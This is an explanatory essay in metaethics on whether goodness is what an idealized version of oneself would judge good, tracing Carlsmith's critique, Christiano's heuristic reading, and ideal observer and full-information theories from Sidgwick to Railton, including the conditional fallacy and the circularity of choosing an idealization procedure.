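# Is the Good What an Idealized Version of Yourself Would Judge Good? The Claim as Definition and as Heuristic

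## What the claim says, and two ways to read it

People who are unsure whether something is good often ask what they would think of it if they knew more, had more time or were less upset. This habit rests on the claim that a thing is good if an idealized version of oneself would judge it good. An idealized self is a hypothetical version of a person, improved in some stated way, such as by having more information, time, safety or calm. As advice, the claim is familiar and fairly modest. Some philosophers have also taken it as an account of what goodness is, which makes it a claim in metaethics, the study of what value is and how anyone could know about it.

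In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) criticized the claim as an account of the good. Paul Christiano accepted the criticism in a comment on the essay but kept the claim as advice. He thought that counting a thing as good to the degree that his idealized self would judge it good was a useful heuristic, but not a workable definition.

Carlsmith writes essays on philosophy, futurism and other subjects. He had treated the account as roughly his best guess in metaethics, and he wrote the essay to work through what bothered him about it: it seems circular, it may give no determinate answer, and it casts people as followers of a self they have not become. Christiano's doctorate was in learning theory, the mathematics of how machines learn from data. When Filan (2021) interviewed him that December, he was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, working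 on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. Before that he had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. He had thought about idealized selves for some time. His comment mentions an earlier piece of his with a thought experiment like one of Carlsmith's, and Carlsmith's reply dates that piece to 2012. The year fits Christiano (2012), *A formalization of indirect normativity*, a post in which he tried to specify a goal precisely by pointing to the outcome of a process of reflection instead of stating what the goal contains, an approach called indirect normativity.

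### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence that Christiano accepted as a heuristic and rejected as a definition can express at least four claims, about what the word "good" means, what makes things good, which things are good, and what counts as evidence that a thing is good. A person can consistently accept some and deny others. The example of a thermometer helps to distinguish them.

Read as a claim about meaning, the claim says that to call a thing good is just to say that one's idealized self would judge it good. The parallel claim about temperature is that "it is warm in here" means "a thermometer in here would show a high number". That is hard to believe, because people talked about warm rooms, and understood one another, long before anyone built a thermometer. The definition of goodness has another problem, because it contains the word it is meant to define. Carlsmith illustrates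 this with a toy view on which the good is whatever a person would believe good if she had full information, meaning that she knew, and could vividly grasp, all the relevant facts. Suppose she gets the information and asks whether pleasure is good. Since she now has full information, her view implies that the answer depends on whether she believes pleasure is good, which is what she is trying to decide. Carlsmith points out that if she can bring herself to believe that pleasure is good, her belief will be true, but nothing in the view helps her reach that belief.

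A defender can avoid this particular loop by replacing "judge good" with another attitude, such as desire, whose content need not mention goodness. Philosophers who do this are usually asking what makes things good, not what the word "good" means. Subjectivism is the family of views that a person's attitudes determine what is good for her or relative to her. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes the version about well-being, on which a person's favourable attitudes, which are neither true nor false and not dictated by reason, ground the truths about what is good for her. Subjectivists tend to admit that people's actual attitudes can favour things that are not good for them. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

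Idealization is the usual remedy, and Carlsmith calls the resulting view idealizing subjectivism. *On the limits of idealized values* defines it as the view that a thing is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure.

- "Intrinsically valuable relative to a person" means, roughly, that the thing gives that person reasons to act for its own sake, whatever it may or may not do for others.
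- An evaluative attitude is a judgement, desire, endorsement or commitment by which someone treats a thing as good or bad. Defenders of the view disagree about which of these matters.
- An idealization procedure is the process that would turn the actual person into the idealized self. It might consist in learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly, losing one's biases, or becoming consistent.
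- Reflective equilibrium, which some defenders take as the end point of the procedure, is a state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together and further reflection changes nothing.

In one of Carlsmith's cases, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy. But the puppy is a simple robot without consciousness, made by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. Here the evaluative attitude is Alfred's caring, the procedure is learning what the puppy is, and the idealized self is the Alfred who has learned it. An idealizing subjectivist can therefore say that the robot's "happiness" has no value relative to Alfred, even though he sincerely wants it.

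A claim about what makes things good need not be a claim about what the word "good" means. Physicists discovered that the temperature of a gas depends on the motion of its molecules, though nobody had meant anything about molecules by the word "warm". Similarly, an idealizing subjectivist can hold that idealized attitudes make things valuable while granting that ordinary speakers aren't thinking of such attitudes when they call something good.

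A much weaker claim than either of these is that the good things are exactly the things a person's idealized self would judge good. This leaves open why the two match. The goodness of the things might explain the judgements, as a room's temperature explains the readings of a perfect thermometer. The judgements might instead explain the goodness, or some further fact might explain both.

The claim about evidence does not even require an idealized self's judgement to match what is good in every case. The judgement could be good evidence of what is good, or a good guide to action, without being infallible and without making anything good. An ordinary thermometer may be half a degree out, and badly wrong in direct sun, but it is still sensible to look at it before deciding what to wear. Nobody, however, has an idealized self to consult. Someone who asks what her better informed self would think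 has only her own present guess, which can be wrong even if that self's judgement would be right. She may do better to improve her actual circumstances, by learning more or calming down, and then see what she thinks.

If the idealized self's judgement is what makes things good, then the things it would judge good are exactly the things that are good. If those two lists match, the judgement is excellent evidence for anyone who can find out what it would be. Neither implication holds in reverse. "Definition" can cover both the claim about meaning and the claim about what makes things good, but Carlsmith's target is the second. On the definition reading, a thing is good if and only if, and because, the idealized self would judge it good. On the heuristic reading, the idealized self's judgement serves as evidence and guidance about what is good.

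### The Euthyphro question

The two readings differ in where they put the word "because". In *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, Walden (2015) retells a dialogue by Plato in which Socrates asks Euthyphro whether the gods value piety because it is good, or whether piety is good because the gods value it. Walden notes that the same question can be asked with any property in place of goodness, any attitude or activity in place of valuing, and any class of individuals in place of the gods. For an idealized self, the question is whether she judges a thing good because it is good, or whether it is good because she judges it good.

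Several well-known theories take the second option, though they differ in whom they choose as the judge. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups together divine command theories, ideal observer theories and some dispositional theories of value because they all characterize morality by the reactions of certain kinds of individuals. The definition reading is a theory of this kind, with the person's own improved self as the judge.

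A realist about value takes the first option, holding that some things are good independently of anyone's attitudes, actual or idealized. The realist thinks goodness is like temperature. A thermometer shows 20 degrees because it is 20 degrees. The subjectivist thinks goodness is more like a short school day under a rule that lessons end early whenever the thermometer in the yard shows 30. The reading makes the day short, so the thermometer cannot be wrong about whether the day is short, even if it hangs in full sun while the air is cool.

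The school might change its wording to refer to what a well-placed thermometer would show, much as a subjectivist might move from actual to idealized attitudes. But the school can explain "well-placed" in terms of the real temperature, while a subjectivist has no independent goodness to appeal to. This is why Carlsmith has trouble settling which idealization counts.

A realist could accept Carlsmith's definition if it left out "and because", as Carlsmith himself points out. Suppose that value is objective and that full information includes the facts about value. Anyone who went through the procedure would then recognize what is valuable, so a thing would be valuable if and only if the idealized self valued it. The "if and only if" would be true because the idealized self had discovered what is valuable, and an idealizing subjectivist has to deny that explanation. For the same reason, the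 dispute would not be settled if every human being, once idealized, valued the same things. A realist could say that they had all detected the same facts, and a subjectivist could say that their shared attitudes made those things valuable.

In the discussion under the essay, Carlsmith distinguishes three views. Two are kinds of realism, which hold that value is independent of a person's attitudes. On the first, her idealized attitudes always match what is valuable, and on the second they may be mistaken. The third view is idealizing subjectivism, on which her idealized attitudes cannot be mistaken because they determine what is valuable. The heuristic reading is compatible with all three, although on the second it needs some assurance that mistakes are rare. Another participant compared the claim with mathematics and science. One could say that what a person should believe in those fields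 is determined by what an idealized version of her would believe, but the idea has little appeal now that more direct accounts are available. Most people would expect an ideal mathematician to believe the true theorems, but few would think that her belief makes them true.

One argument for realism starts from the idealized self's own reasons. Suppose a person's idealized self condemns cruelty to cats, presumably mainly because the cat suffers. A critic can ask why the suffering is not enough to make the cruelty bad, with her condemnation merely a response to it. If she has no reasons, however, it is unclear why her condemnation should carry any weight. The subjectivist can reply that the idealized self does object to the cat's suffering, and need not think about her own attitudes when she objects. But on this view the suffering counts against the act, relative to this person, only because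 she would care about it under the right conditions. Whether this reply is satisfying depends on whether one thinks suffering could count against an act when no one, however improved, would care.

The two readings also differ when the idealized self approves of something appalling. On the heuristic reading, we would naturally suspect that the procedure has gone wrong, just as we would suspect a thermometer that showed 60 degrees in a freezing room. On the definition reading, we can't use the appalling result to check the procedure. If the procedure was the correct one, the appalling thing is valuable relative to that person. Carlsmith accepts that, on this view, a perfectly coherent agent who wanted to maximize suffering might be making no mistake relative to its own values.

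### What Christiano kept

In a short comment, Christiano wrote that the heuristic matters when people are badly placed to work out directly what is good, for instance because they are busy fending off catastrophe or competing with one another, and when they can construct an idealized self that they would trust more than themselves. That self could direct further idealization in small steps, with the self at each step approving the next. But he thought the simple form of the heuristic soon loses its value once the most urgent and obvious defects are gone, and that hard questions remain about which idealizations are best and, eventually, about what is good. He added that even the early steps involve value judgements, since a human being is not a single coherent entity and different procedures could balance conflicting desires differently.

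Carlsmith agreed that the heuristic is useful, and he thought it reasonable to defer to the version with small steps, including on how to continue idealizing. So the two men held similar views on practice.

A person can give up the definition without becoming a realist. In the same discussion, Carlsmith objects that robust realism requires a richer metaphysics than the evidence supports, and that realists have almost no explanation of why human beliefs about value would match the independent facts. He prefers to say that people choose how much authority to give the various selves they might become. Anyone who agrees with him and still uses the heuristic has to explain what the idealized self's judgement is evidence of, if goodness is neither an independent fact nor whatever that self would approve.

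## Theories that define the good by idealized attitudes

Philosophers have proposed versions of the claim as a definition since the nineteenth century, but they were not all defining the same thing. Some were defining what is good for a particular person, and others what is morally right or what people have reason to do. Their definitions share a form, which Lewis (1999) states as a schema in *Dispositional theories of value*: something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then asks what valuing is, what kinds of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and what sort of necessity, if any, the "if and only if" carries.

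### Sidgwick and perfect foresight

The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick worked through an early version in detail in *Methods of Ethics*. He starts from Hobbes's remark that each man calls good whatever he desires. For simplicity, he considers only what a person desires for himself and for its own sake. People desire things they know are bad for them, such as champagne that they know will disagree with them. Sidgwick explains that they foresee the bad effects without "fore-feeling" them, so the foresight does too little to change the desire. A thing can also disappoint when it comes, even apart from its effects. He concludes that actual desire picks out only apparent good.

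He therefore turns from what a person desires to what is desirable. A thing is desirable, he suggests, to the degree that a person would desire it if they thought they could get it by their own action and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. He includes the condition about getting it because prudent people learn to suppress wishes for things they can't bring about, such as fine weather or perfect health, yet do not think these any less good.

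Something desirable in this sense may still be bad on the whole because of what it leads to. A person's good on the whole would then be what he would desire and seek *now* if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of every course open to him. The definition appeals to what he would want before acting because some conduct changes what people want. A man may sink into the life of "a contented pig" and never regret it, but his later contentment does not prove that he chose well.

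Sidgwick found this definition intelligible and admissible, and noted that it involves only actual or hypothetical facts, with no separate judgement of value. But he thought another definition was closer to common sense. On that definition, a person's ultimate good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and he considered only his own existence. Good without qualification is what he would desire, as a rational being, if he had equal concern for all existence. Sobel lists Sidgwick among the philosophers who developed or endorsed full-information accounts of well-being, and traces the approach to John Stuart Mill's test of asking which option people prefer when fully acquainted with both. Sidgwick's first definition fits well as a full-information account, but the second depends on what "reason" requires, which full information may not settle.

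### Observers, advisors and fully rational selves

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth defined ethical terms by the reactions of an ideal observer. On his account, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them all vividly. The observer is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. Firth had to leave moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because the definition would otherwise rely on the facts it was meant to explain.

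Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that in such theories the observer's attitudes make actions right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) treats Firth's theory as dispositional, because the truth of an ethical statement depends on how someone would react, and absolute, because the reactions that count do not vary from speaker to speaker. On this view, if one doctor thinks it right to lie to a dying patient and another thinks it wrong, they disagree about how the same ideal observers would react, and they can't both be correct.

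Richard Brandt held an ideal observer theory in his early work. Kawall reports that Brandt saw merit in Firth's version partly because it explains why people value advice from those who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt instead defined the good by the desires of the person concerned. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts her desires with the relevant information. What is good for her is, roughly, what she would want afterwards. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles. The professor would already prefer the new post if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him. If the therapy would extinguish this aversion, as it may well do, then the new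 post is better for him by Brandt's definition.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) distinguishes the person whose good is in question from the idealized person whose wants determine it. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of her own psychology, body, history and circumstances. She becomes A+, who never errs in choosing means to her ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. Norlin (1995) asks more simply what a person's fully informed self, or "Ideal Advisor", would have that person pursue. Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) describes the ideal behind such accounts as a "birds-eye point of view" on all the lives a person might lead.

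Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example. Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, but clear liquids would help him and milk would not. Idealized Lonnie knows this and would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so they are good for him. Whether they are good for him depends on facts about his body and situation, not on what he thinks. He may also discover this by accident, if he drinks some, feels better, and gradually comes to want them whenever he feels ill in that way.

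Railton counts himself a realist because such facts do not depend on Lonnie's opinions. But what idealized Lonnie wants still determines what is good for Lonnie, so this is not realism about value in Carlsmith's sense. It also isn't a complete theory of morality. *Facts and values* (Railton, 2003) is about non-moral goodness, the kind at issue when people dispute which lives are good to lead, and leaves moral and aesthetic value aside.

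David Lewis aims to define value in general. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. His theory reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology. Lewis denies that this reduction makes people's current opinions about value automatically true. He also denies that other things would have been values if people had had different dispositions, though he admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying this.

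Lewis first presented the theory at the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), which opens with a puzzle from Michael Smith. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs. They also seem to be necessarily connected with motivation, since someone who thinks an act right normally has some inclination to do it. But motivation requires desire, and a belief does not by itself guarantee any desire. Smith thought a dispositional theory could reconcile these claims by treating the belief that an act is right as a belief about what one would desire under suitable conditions. On this view, someone who believes she would want to keep a promise if she were thinking properly, but has no inclination to keep it, is irrational by her own standards.

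In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith proposed that a person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if and only if she would, if fully rational, want herself to do it in those circumstances. Full rationality includes having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and making one's desires into a coherent and unified set. Smith expected all fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, an assumption that Carlsmith's definition of idealizing subjectivism does not include.

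| Theory | Whose attitudes | Which attitude | What idealization | What it defines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick, first definition | The person's own, before the choice | Desire | Perfect forecast, imagined as well as known | A person's own good |
| Firth | Any ideal observer's | An ethical reaction, such as approval | Non-moral omniscience, vivid imagination, impartiality, calm, consistency | Moral rightness and other ethical properties |
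| Brandt, 1979 | The person's own | Desire | Repeated, vivid exposure to relevant facts | A person's own good |
| Railton | The informed self's, on the actual self's behalf | Wanting the actual self to want or seek something | Full information and faultless choice of means | A person's non-moral good |
| Lewis | "Ours" | Desire to desire | Fullest imaginative acquaintance | Value in general |
| Smith, 1994 | The person's own, with convergence expected | Desire about what to do in her actual circumstances | True beliefs and a coherent set of desires | Reasons for action |
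| Carlsmith | The person's own | Any evaluative attitude | Left open | Intrinsic value relative to a person, as a source of reasons |

The last column matters because a definition can work for one of these subjects and fail for another. A fully informed mother might want to give her son a kidney, knowing it will leave her worse off, and she may have an excellent reason to do so. But if everything her informed self wanted were good for her, informed self-sacrifice would be impossible. Sobel notes that this is why theories of well-being have traditionally counted only some of a person's informed desires, and that it has proved hard to say which. Theories about reasons for action have not needed this restriction.

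### Being wrong without independent values

The appeal of these definitions starts with ordinary cases in which new information seems to improve a person's desires. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that a thirsty man stops wanting to drink what is in his glass when he learns that it is poison, and that someone may stop wanting to see a man hanged on learning that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused.

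Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* adds some philosophical motives for idealizing subjectivism. The view suits those who doubt that value is a brute feature of the world, and those who think, like Hume, that people can learn from the world how to achieve their ends but not which ends to have. It also keeps some link between what is valuable and what moves people to act. Its main appeal for him is that it lets people question their values and be wrong about them, since wanting a thing or believing it valuable doesn't settle whether it is.

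He gives eight cases. In the simplest, Alfred takes his robot puppy to the park, trying to make a conscious animal happy, and fails. Alfred can correct his belief about how to achieve his end without changing the end itself. His mistake is therefore about means, much like that of the man with the glass of poison.

Francene's mistake is different, because her preferences form a cycle. She prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she will pay to swap a ticket for one she prefers. If she starts with Los Angeles, she pays to switch to San Francisco, then to New York, and then back to Los Angeles. On reflection she would rank New York first, San Francisco second, and Los Angeles third. She could learn from losing money that something in her preferences has to change. But dropping any one of the three preferences would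 end the cycle, so she couldn't learn from the loss which one to drop. If New York is best for her, that is because she would rank it first after reflecting, not because she was wrong about any of the cities.

Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes that she did not. She may already know what the suffering would be like and how to cause it, and learning more about how would only make her better at it. A definition that counts her desire as a mistake must give more weight to her wish to be free of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" also does this by appealing to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were.

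The other cases resemble Francene's and Harriet's more than Alfred's. Denny already knows that giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would save several lives in expectation, but he would give up buying a grand piano only if he imagined this vividly. Ernesto, trapped by a boulder, knows that he will die unless he cuts off his hand, but he lacks the will he would have in a calmer moment. Betty would disown her passion for a cause if she realized that it came from a wish to impress a friend. That discovery would be about herself and wouldn't necessarily show that the cause does less good than she thought. Cindy would switch from maximizing average happiness to maximizing total happiness if she saw the odd implications of her view. Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.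 He also sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases, and he would drop the second intuition if he had to drop one.

Carlsmith says that only Alfred's case is straightforwardly a mistake about means, and he wonders whether idealizing subjectivism appeals to people partly because they confuse it with correcting such mistakes. This suspicion seems fair, since a theory that identified a person's good with whatever would in fact serve her present ends could also explain Alfred's mistake. Idealized attitudes are needed only where the ends themselves conflict or change, and those are the cases where it is least obvious why the idealized attitude should take priority.

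### The conditional fallacy

In 1978 Robert Shope described a mistake he called the conditional fallacy, which is to define a fact by what would happen under a certain condition while overlooking that the condition would change that fact. Suppose we defined a sleeping person as someone who would truthfully answer "yes" if we woke her and asked whether she was asleep. Anyone we woke would be awake and would truthfully answer "no", so by this definition nobody is ever asleep.

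The simplest definition of a person's good by her idealized desires has the same fault. It holds that a thing is good for her if and only if she would want it for herself if she were fully informed. Suppose a woman knows no astronomy and would love an evening course in it. The course is good for her partly because she has so much to learn. If she were fully informed, she would already know all of astronomy, so she would have nothing to learn from the course and no wish to take it. The definition therefore implies that the course is not good for the actual woman, because idealizing her removes the ignorance that helped make it good.

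A lost walker has a similar reason to ask the way, although her fully informed self would not need to. An idealized self can also want to do something that the actual person should not. A climber who knew the strength of every hold might want to climb without a rope, but it would be a bad idea for the actual climber to do the same.

### What Railton's advisor solves

Railton meant his definition to avoid this fallacy. A+ considers what to want for A, who still has her ordinary ignorance and needs. The fully informed astronomer can see that a beginner would enjoy the course, and want her to take it, without wanting to take it herself.

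Smith later described the same contrast as the difference between treating the idealized self as an example and treating her as an advisor. He illustrated it with a case from Gary Watson. A squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that if he went over to shake his opponent's hand, he would hit him with the racket. His calm self would go over and shake hands, but if the actual player followed that example, he would hit the man. As an advisor who knew about his temper, his calm self would tell him to leave the court.

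The advisor model must still specify which of A's limitations to hold fixed. A+ knows which road leads home, so she might want the lost walker to take it without stopping to ask. That would be the best outcome, but the walker could reach it only by luck. To advise the walker to ask, which is the sensible result, A+ must treat the walker's ignorance as part of her "condition" and choose among the things the walker could reasonably do given that ignorance. Railton's phrase about A's actual condition allows this reading, but it leaves open how much of A's ignorance, temper or weakness to treat as unalterable, and the advice can depend on that choice.

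Another difficulty arises because Railton defines A's good by what A+ would want A *to want*. Suppose an insomniac would fall asleep at once if she wanted to stay awake, because trying to sleep keeps her up. Her informed self might well want her to want to stay awake, but it would be absurd to conclude that staying awake is good for her. That self approves of the desire because of its effects, not because its object is good. A defender could instead define a person's good as what A+ would want *for* her, but that differs from Railton's formula.

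*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes a case in which the original fallacy returns. Suppose A's strongest desire is never to become stupider than she has been, and she would rather die than let that happen. Becoming informed and efficient need not remove this desire, so A+ may share it. But A+ is vastly cleverer than A, so she would see being in A's condition as a terrible decline and, given her desire, would want to die. Railton's formula then seems to imply that death is good for A, even though A has not declined at all.

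The post offers two solutions. The first, from Liz Harman, holds fixed what A's desire is about, so that A+ wants only that A not fall below A's present level. The second has A+ suppose that she is and always has been A, and ask what to want on that supposition. A reader objected in the comments that A's condition includes not being A+, so the supposition was ill defined. The post's author replied that A+ could use everything she knows as plain facts about the world while setting aside that she is the one who knows it, much as children pretend to be someone else. Harman's solution seems simpler because it doesn't require A+ to imagine being A. But both solutions add something to Railton's wording, which shows that turning the idealized self into an advisor does not by itself block every form of the fallacy.

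Zhuang raises a more general objection, about things that are good for a person in themselves and not as means. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign city and wants to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival nearby. Idealized David would want him to go to the festival. Zhuang argues that if outside observers cannot know this, the account is circular, because David's good rests on what David thinks good. If they know it from David's present love of music, his good is not independent of his present state of mind. If they know it only because he would love music once idealized, that gives the actual David, who may not care for music, no reason to go.

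The charge of circularity is weak. Observers may be unable to find out what idealized David would want, but that does not show that the definition appeals to his beliefs about the good. Kawall makes a related point about ideal observers, whose reactions could determine what is right even if nobody settled moral questions by trying to imagine them. The charge about the idealized music lover is stronger, but treating the idealized self as an advisor may answer it. If the festival would bore David as he actually is, his informed self knows that and has little reason to recommend it. If he would love the music as soon as he heard it, his current lack of desire matters much less. Sobel gives the example of someone who has never tasted pineapple and does not want any, but would love it and so would benefit from eating it.

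The hardest question is whether A+ has to keep A's ultimate ends. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* points out that if she does, it is unclear why Railton needs her. One could say that A's good is whatever would best fulfil the ends A already has, and treat A+ as a vivid way of describing the facts about means. If A+ can acquire new ends, there must be some reason why those ends bear on A's good. According to the post, Railton allowed, when its author asked him, that information could change a person's ends. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy plainly allows this too.

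The author replies with an example. Suppose learning all the facts about snails caused people to have an ultimate desire to count blades of grass. A fully informed self would want to count them, and might want the actual self to do so too. But the facts about snails would only have triggered the desire; they would be no reason to count grass. The author would give weight to a new desire only if it were a rational response to what the person had learned. A definition that idealizes only information and the choice of means has no standard for telling which responses are rational in this sense.

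Another commenter suggested accepting that counting grass would be in people's interest if they were really like that, but saw little reason to think they are. The commenter added that A+, being informed, would know where the desire came from and might want to be rid of it. That would help only if A+ also had a desire strong enough to oppose the counting, and the definition doesn't ensure that she would.

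## Which idealization counts: the problem of circularity

It would be odd for someone to want to count grass because she had learned about snails, but brainwashing raises the same difficulty in a more familiar form. A skilled brainwasher can replace a person's muddled, conflicting values with settled ones. If something is valuable relative to her because she would value it after some idealization procedure, a defender of the definition has to explain why brainwashing doesn't count as one.

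The defender can't pick out good procedures by whether their results are true, as we can with thermometers. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith considers whether we could instead test whether a procedure preserves the person's values. He imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in the part of its software that fixes its goals. We could make Clippy smarter and better informed, then read that part of the software to check that its values hadn't changed. But we could have read its values there at the start, without idealizing Clippy. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such record of their values, only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits. Idealization has to turn these into definite values, so we can't test it by checking whether the person's values stayed the same.

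Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on her. After reading it, she would think it had shown her the truth, but for now she may regard it as a kind of brainwashing. It is not obvious whether her idealized self has read the book.

One test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. An orator who could have convinced her of anything seems a poor guide. But people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few of us would call that brainwashing, while the novel may work only because of what is in it. We also distrust the orator mainly because his persuasiveness has so little to do with the truth, and a subjectivist can't use that reason here.

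Carlsmith considers three ways a defender could identify the right procedure: without referring to the person's attitudes, by appeal to her actual attitudes, or by appeal to her idealized attitudes.

### A procedure that does not depend on the person's attitudes

Full information is the most promising idealization. It prevents mistakes about means, like Alfred's mistake about his robot puppy, but Carlsmith offers a better defence of it. A fully informed person has nothing left to learn about the world. If there are also no independent facts about value, she does not value anything out of ignorance, and she has no reason to put off a decision in case she later turns out to have been wrong.

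Carlsmith is sympathetic to this but has several doubts. One concerns people who care little about the truth and would, given the chance, stop inquiring and accept comforting falsehoods. If we require such a person to know everything before we ask what is valuable relative to them, we seem to be imposing a value they do not share.

Full information may also settle very little. If Hume was right that the facts we have now can't tell us what to want for its own sake, it is unclear why having all the facts would help. Francene could learn everything about her three cities and still have to decide which preference to drop. Her decision might also depend on the order in which she learned the facts.

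Defenders therefore add further conditions, each of which involves a choice. Some require the person to reach reflective equilibrium, but they must then say how she should weigh simple principles against her intuitions about particular cases. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that she should use whatever standards of reasoning work in physics, mathematics and statistics. Scientists have reason to favour simple theories if simple theories are often true, but that reason doesn't obviously carry over to questions where there is no truth to find. Other defenders imagine many copies of the person arguing, trading and voting, or a parliament with members for each of her moral outlooks. These bodies would need rules, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone could identify the best ones without making value judgements.

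The same problem arises with the qualities that theorists give an idealized self, such as calmness. A subjectivist has to explain why a person's calm judgements should count for more than their heated ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes how John Rawls, who gave the method its standard form, wanted people to start from judgements made when they had the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach the right decision. For example, they should be reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose. These conditions make sense if there is a right decision that fear makes harder to see. But if reflection is what makes a decision right, we need some other reason to leave out what people think when they are frightened.

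Deciding which intuitions to remove as biases often requires a moral judgement. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, yet would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. The philosopher Peter Singer attributes the difference to emotional responses that evolved when the only way to kill someone was at close quarters. He argues that whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago makes no moral difference. He may well be right, but that is a moral judgement, so a procedure that discards the footbridge intuition as a bias already contains part of Singer's ethics.

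Some biases are easier to identify. The encyclopedia also reports a study in which professional philosophers' judgments varied with the order and wording of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Hardly anyone thinks the order of presentation matters morally, so these philosophers were unreliable by their own standards. This suggests a defender should look for the right procedure in what the person already accepts.

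### A procedure that the person already accepts

On this approach, a person should use one form of reflective equilibrium rather than another because it is the one she uses or trusts. This fits the subjectivist idea that the standards for judging her conduct should be her own. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a defence of Rawls's method, also gives the approach some support. Critics complain that the method does not determine which principles to adopt. The paper replies that this complaint assumes some way of settling the matter that does not depend on anyone's judgements, and that there is no such way.

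A defender can add that people are already working out what they value. Someone halfway through a long sum doesn't know the answer, but her figures and the rules of arithmetic determine it. Similarly, a person may be unsure of her values only because she hasn't finished working them out, and idealization would simply complete the process.

Carlsmith finds this picture too hopeful. Most people have no explicit plan for working out their values, and they may be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. He compares their situation to that of a group that disagrees about voting procedures and is told to vote on the question by the best procedure. The sort of moral parliament a person would set up might depend on the weather, their breakfast or the books they had read. We could ask them which choice best represented their real plan, but their answer might depend on the same circumstances.

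It is also unclear why a person's attitudes about procedures should override all her other attitudes. We would naturally side with Harriet's wish to be free of her sadistic desire, but that wish is also a desire, and being about the other desire does not seem enough to give it priority. Similarly, if consistency is one of the things a person values, we need to know why she should give up her other values whenever they conflict with it. Carlsmith suspects there is more to be said for consistency but does not try to say it.

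The most serious objection is that a person could no longer be wrong about how to reflect. A woman who has always settled moral questions by adopting the simplest principle that fits most of her intuitions might discover that this method would require her to give up any special concern for her own children. In ordinary reflection, she could either accept the result or decide that the method is flawed. But if her present method determines what is valuable relative to her, the second response is a mistake.

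We think other people can make mistakes of this kind. Some would choose to fix their beliefs early and ignore all later evidence. Others might happily look at a pattern of whirling pixels that reprogrammed everyone who saw it. We would naturally say that these people would choose a different procedure if they were thinking better.

### A procedure that the idealized self would choose

If the idealized self chooses the idealization procedure, a person's present choice of procedure can be mistaken, which is an advantage. But we need to know which idealized self chooses. If it is the one produced by the procedure she would choose once idealized, the answer is circular. Similarly, even if the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select, that doesn't tell us how to count votes.

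We might try to break the circle by adding checks. Suppose a person spends a year thinking about her values. She could go wrong, so we appoint a panel to approve each step. The panel could go wrong too, so we appoint a second panel to check the first. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, provided they took no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about that step for a thousand years. He then wonders why he should not use a hundred copies, a billion years or another level of reviewers. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number, in which every answer can be beaten.

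We stop checking when another check would take more effort than it is worth. Legal systems do something similar when they let a final court end disputes, even though that court can make mistakes. Carlsmith accepts that people can stop for such reasons when they have limited resources, or when they only want a process that they would trust more than themselves. So the regress does little harm to the heuristic reading. On the definition reading, though, the procedure's result is what makes things valuable. If one more check would have changed the result, it is hard to see why the unchecked result should determine what is valuable. A defender can hope that further checks would eventually stop changing the result, but the definition does not guarantee it.

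A similar regress arises whenever one belief needs another to justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two usual ways of ending it. Foundationalists allow some beliefs to be justified without support from others, much as someone might treat her present method of reflection as final. Coherentists allow beliefs to support one another, much as someone might accept a method because its own results support it.

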